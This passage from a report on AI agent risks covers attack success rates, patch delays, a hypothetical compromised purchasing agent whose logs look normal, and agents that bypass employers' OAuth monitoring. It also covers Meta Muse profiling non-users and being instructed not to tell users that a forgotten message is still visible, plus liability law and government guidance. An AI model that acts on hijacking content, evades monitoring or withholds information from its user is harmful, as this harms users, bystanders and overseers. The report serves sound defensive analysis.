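Real products fall in between. Outcomes vary because a model's output is partly random, users have different files and settings, and a company may send their tasks to different models. But the attack on Claude Code's auto mode that reportedly worked 80% of the time shows that outcomes can still be very similar. A record without victims is also weaker evidence of safety when failures are correlated. In the extreme case above, a product would have a 79% chance of going two years without a victim (0.99²⁴).

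The number of people an attack harms also depends on how quickly the maker fixes the flaw. Meta fixed the flaw in Muse's Mac app within a day, while OpenAI took 81 days to fix the memory flaws that Radware had reported. If an attack reached 1,000 new users a day and worked on half of them, it would harm 500 people in one day and 40,500 in 81 days. Makers can often fix a cloud service for all its users at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, whereas updates to ordinary software may take months to reach everyone.

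Failures can also spread from one agent to another. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents rely on its results. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

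### Agents at work that employers can't see

An employee can install a personal agent and connect it to a work mailbox without involving the IT department, unless the employer has blocked such connections. Columbus tested Muse this way and built a working application for tracking business deals in seven plain-language requests. Muse took nine seconds to add a row to a connected Google spreadsheet.

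Columbus used a personal Google account with no company systems attached, so the test doesn't show whether an employer's controls would have caught this. It also doesn't show how many employees use Muse for work. A security team would have trouble finding out, because Muse shows its activity record only to the individual user.

Employers can still look for signs in their own systems. When an employee approves an access token through OAuth, the mail or storage service can record the approval for an administrator to review. An employee can instead give the agent an API key, a code that lets a program use a service. As Columbus points out, this creates no OAuth approval, so a team that monitors only those approvals will miss the connection. To find it, the team would also have to check who has created keys and review the service's own logs.

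Employers have more control over agents they buy themselves. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), administrators can disable apps, limit them to certain roles and restrict which actions they allow. Each employee still has to link their own account before using an app. Only workspace owners and administrators can add custom apps. OpenAI doesn't vet custom apps and advises companies to treat anything sent to them as shared with an outsider. Some standard apps may be on by default, so an administrator who leaves the settings unchanged may have allowed more than intended.

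Anthropic's controls had a larger gap in July 2026. According to Borah, Cowork's activity was missing from the company's audit logs, compliance interface and data exports, even on the Enterprise plan. Companies could send a feed of technical events to their own monitoring systems, but by default it left out prompts and tool names. After a leak, a security team might therefore know that a session took place but not what the agent did. Borah works for Akto, which sells security software for agents, so he has an interest in emphasizing such gaps.

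Enterprise customers could at least manage logins and roles centrally, and Cowork's access to the Chrome browser was off by default for them. The Team plan was more permissive, and individual plans gave employers no controls. An employee on a company laptop could avoid the company's settings by switching to a personal account, unless the company's network allowed only approved accounts.

Microsoft's tools for managing and restricting agents (Agent 365 and Guardian Agents) and the other companies' administrator settings are most useful for agents the employer already knows about. Borah sensibly recommends starting with an inventory of every agent in use and what it can access.

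### People who never agreed

When users connect a mailbox to an agent, they also give it access to what other people have sent them, such as a friend's email about a divorce or a job applicant's résumé. The people who sent these messages had no say in that decision.

TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined Muse's internal instructions, which users can read through its file browser. Every hour, Muse updates pages about the user and the people who appear in the chats, messages and emails it has read. The pages record how the user met each person, what interests and disputes they have, and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social circle. Muse makes these notes even about people who don't use it.

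A Meta spokesperson didn't dispute the findings. The company said Muse remembers what matters to its user, including information the user chooses to share about others, so that it can be helpful. It also said users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget things.

This answer is reasonable for the user but doesn't help the friend, who can't see the notes or correct them. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) reports that there is no way to opt out. According to TIME, the original message may remain visible in the chat even after Muse has forgotten a fact, and Muse's instructions tell it not to point this out.

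A thief who broke into the user's virtual machine could use the profiles to find out whom to blackmail, without reading thousands of emails. One defense of the profiles is that nothing new leaves the mailbox, since the user could already read the messages, and a human assistant with the same access would also learn who gets along with whom. But few people have such an assistant, and an assistant doesn't update written profiles of everyone in the mailbox each hour.

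Avoiding agents offers little protection once many other people use them. Suppose 3% of people connect their email to an agent, and someone has 100 regular correspondents. If agent users are spread evenly, the chance that at least one of the 100 uses an agent is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Some information also goes back to Meta. Muse's instructions describe lessons that agents on different virtual machines share, such as when users respond best to a suggestion. The agents must first remove names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product overall and doesn't pass them directly from one user's machine to another's. The encrypted version of Muse that Meta has promised would keep Meta out of the virtual machine, but the agent inside would still profile the user's friends.

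In *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, objects to the word "agent" because it can suggest that the software has a duty to act in its user's best interest, as a lawyer or an estate agent might. EPIC says this is far from the reality.

### Apple's warning about access to the whole Mac

Apple has raised a similar concern about agents on its computers. On October 2, 2026, it told developers that it would add controls to Full Disk Access, a macOS permission that lets a program get around most of the system's privacy protections. According to *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* (Pogorelec, 2026), Apple warned that some developers use this permission in ways that may lead people to expose their documents, mail, chats and web history without understanding what they have agreed to. Access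 to communication apps also puts the privacy of the people they write to at risk.

Apple plans to require "very explicit user action" before a program gets Full Disk Access, but hasn't said how the new controls will work or when they will arrive. In early December, it was still advising against giving agents this access, according to *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* (Bonnett, 2026).

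Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls on Mac*, agrees that agents are risky but rejects part of Apple's explanation. Apple says Full Disk Access exists so that backup programs can work. On his own Mac, the programs with this access include a news reader, several utilities, some of Apple's own software and a football game. He worries that Apple may end up restricting useful programs that have nothing to do with AI.

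Apple can set a limit for every agent on a Mac, whoever made it. A clear warning when the user decides whether to give an agent access may also work better than approval requests during a task, because the user sees it once and makes only one decision. But neither will affect agents that read a user's mail in the cloud.

### Websites that don't want agents

Website owners have tried to keep agents out, and Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over one. Perplexity's Comet browser has an agent, the Assistant, that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon complained that the Assistant broke its terms of service and didn't identify itself as an AI agent. It brought the case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

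In March 2026 a district court temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon accounts. According to JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, the judge distinguished the user's consent from the platform's. On this view, a customer couldn't let the Assistant into an account once Amazon had refused.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban on August 4. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

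1. The hacking law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, which means entering the computer system itself.
2. The Assistant is a software tool, not a person.
3. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for using the site.
4. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon's servers.

The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon had argued, for example, that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the judges to reject Amazon's broad reading of the law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Amazon challenged the decision, but the court left it in place on September 10, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects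 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

The decision is narrow. It was a preliminary ruling on two hacking laws, and Amazon can still rely on its terms of service, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Cooley adds that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or one whose maker communicates directly with the website. Muse and Dots use browsers on their makers' cloud computers, so their requests to a shop's website come from there. Meta and OpenAI therefore can't assume that the decision protects them.

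The reasoning may also be awkward for users. If the user is the one who enters the shop's website, a breach of its terms may be the user's, and the shop could close the user's account.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase, a leak or a deleted file?

In the US, the EU and the UK, responsibility for harm caused by an agent depends on older rules about payment cards, contracts, personal data and defective products, rather than on a single law about agents. Courts have barely begun to apply these rules to agents. The table gives the main rules for ordinary consumers.

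| | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong purchase | A $50 limit on liability for unauthorized credit-card charges; returns depend mostly on the shop | 14 days to cancel most online purchases; banks must refund unauthorized payments, usually less €50 at most | 14 days to cancel most online purchases; banks must refund unauthorized payments, usually less £35 at most |
| Leak of personal data | A mixture of state laws and laws for particular industries | A right to compensation from an organization whose breach of the GDPR caused the harm | A similar right under the UK's version of the GDPR |
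| Deleted file | Mostly the product's terms, and negligence law | New product-liability rules cover data that people don't use for work | Repair or compensation if digital content damages a consumer's files through a lack of reasonable care |

If a user asks an agent for a blue chair and it orders a red one, the bank can argue that the user authorized the charge by giving the agent access to the card. This argument is stronger if the user confirmed the item and total on an approval screen. An approval request that the user barely reads can therefore shift responsibility onto them while doing little to prevent the mistake. In the EU and UK, the right to cancel is often more useful than disputing authorization because the buyer doesn't need a reason, though there are exceptions, such as fresh food and made-to-order goods.

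The user has a better case if an attacker hijacked the agent to buy something for the attacker. But the bank might still argue that the user had allowed the agent to spend, and how the older rules apply is unsettled. The protections that come with Link or the user's card may settle many small disputes before anyone has to answer that question.

**Leaks.** The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires organizations to protect the personal data they handle. Datenschutz PRAXIS (2026) explains that their security must be appropriate but need not be perfect. The appropriate level depends on the risk, the available technology, the cost and the type of data, and organizations must reassess it as attacks change. An employer whose agent leaks customer records is therefore not automatically liable, but its defense would be much weaker if it had let staff connect any agent to those records without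 checking what the agent could do.

The GDPR generally doesn't cover someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes, but it does cover the company that provides the agent. If an agent profiles a friend's messages, the friend would therefore normally have to complain about the company instead of the user. This began to matter in practice for OpenAI when Dots reached Europe in December.

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to apply a new directive on defective products, which covers only products that reach the market after that date. The directive treats software as a product and covers the destruction of data, unless the data is used professionally. A family in the EU could therefore have a claim if a defective agent deleted its photographs, but a company that lost a customer database, as Lemkin did, would have to rely on its contract.

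The family would still have to show that the agent was defective, which could be difficult if it followed a vague instruction to "clean up" a folder. The maker holds most of the relevant records, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence.

Companies usually try to use their product terms to leave these losses with the user. Anthropic's terms, for example, make users responsible for what the agent buys, sends and changes. Such terms have more force in the US than in the EU and UK, where a company can't use them to remove a consumer's legal rights and courts can disregard unfair terms.

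### What governments advise, and what they require

Australia and its partners published joint guidance in May 2026 that gives the most direct official advice on agents. It tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive data, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a simpler solution would work, or whether the organization could drop a repetitive task altogether.

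This guidance is far more cautious than companies are when they sell agents. OpenAI, for instance, invites ChatGPT users to connect bank accounts and health records. The guidance is for governments, businesses and operators of critical infrastructure, and doesn't directly address people with personal agents. But home users have no security team, so they have no more reason to take risks with the same kind of data.

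Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped write the joint guidance and has since added to it. According to DIGIT, the agency wants a named human to be accountable for the decision to deploy an agent and for the access it gets, and says an organization that can't monitor or contain an agent isn't ready to use one. In August it advised organizations not to rely only on safeguards built into the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency also recommends logging which system or user took each action and having a way to shut an agent down quickly. The NCSC is still preparing formal guidance to replace the August advice.

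In the US, CISA and the NSA co-wrote the joint guidance. NIST has a voluntary, general framework for managing AI risks and has asked the public for information on how to secure agents. Germany's cybersecurity office, the BSI, warned in January 2026 that attackers can subvert language models, according to CloudComputing-Insider's *Bundesamt für Sicherheit i.d.Informationstechnik*. In 2025, the BSI and its French counterpart published design principles based on trusting no component of a system by default.

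Unlike the data-protection, payment and consumer laws described above, none of this advice is legally binding, but it can still matter in a legal dispute. A regulator deciding whether a company's security was appropriate can ask why the company ignored public warnings from its own government. That question would be especially hard to answer for a company that kept no record of its agent's actions.
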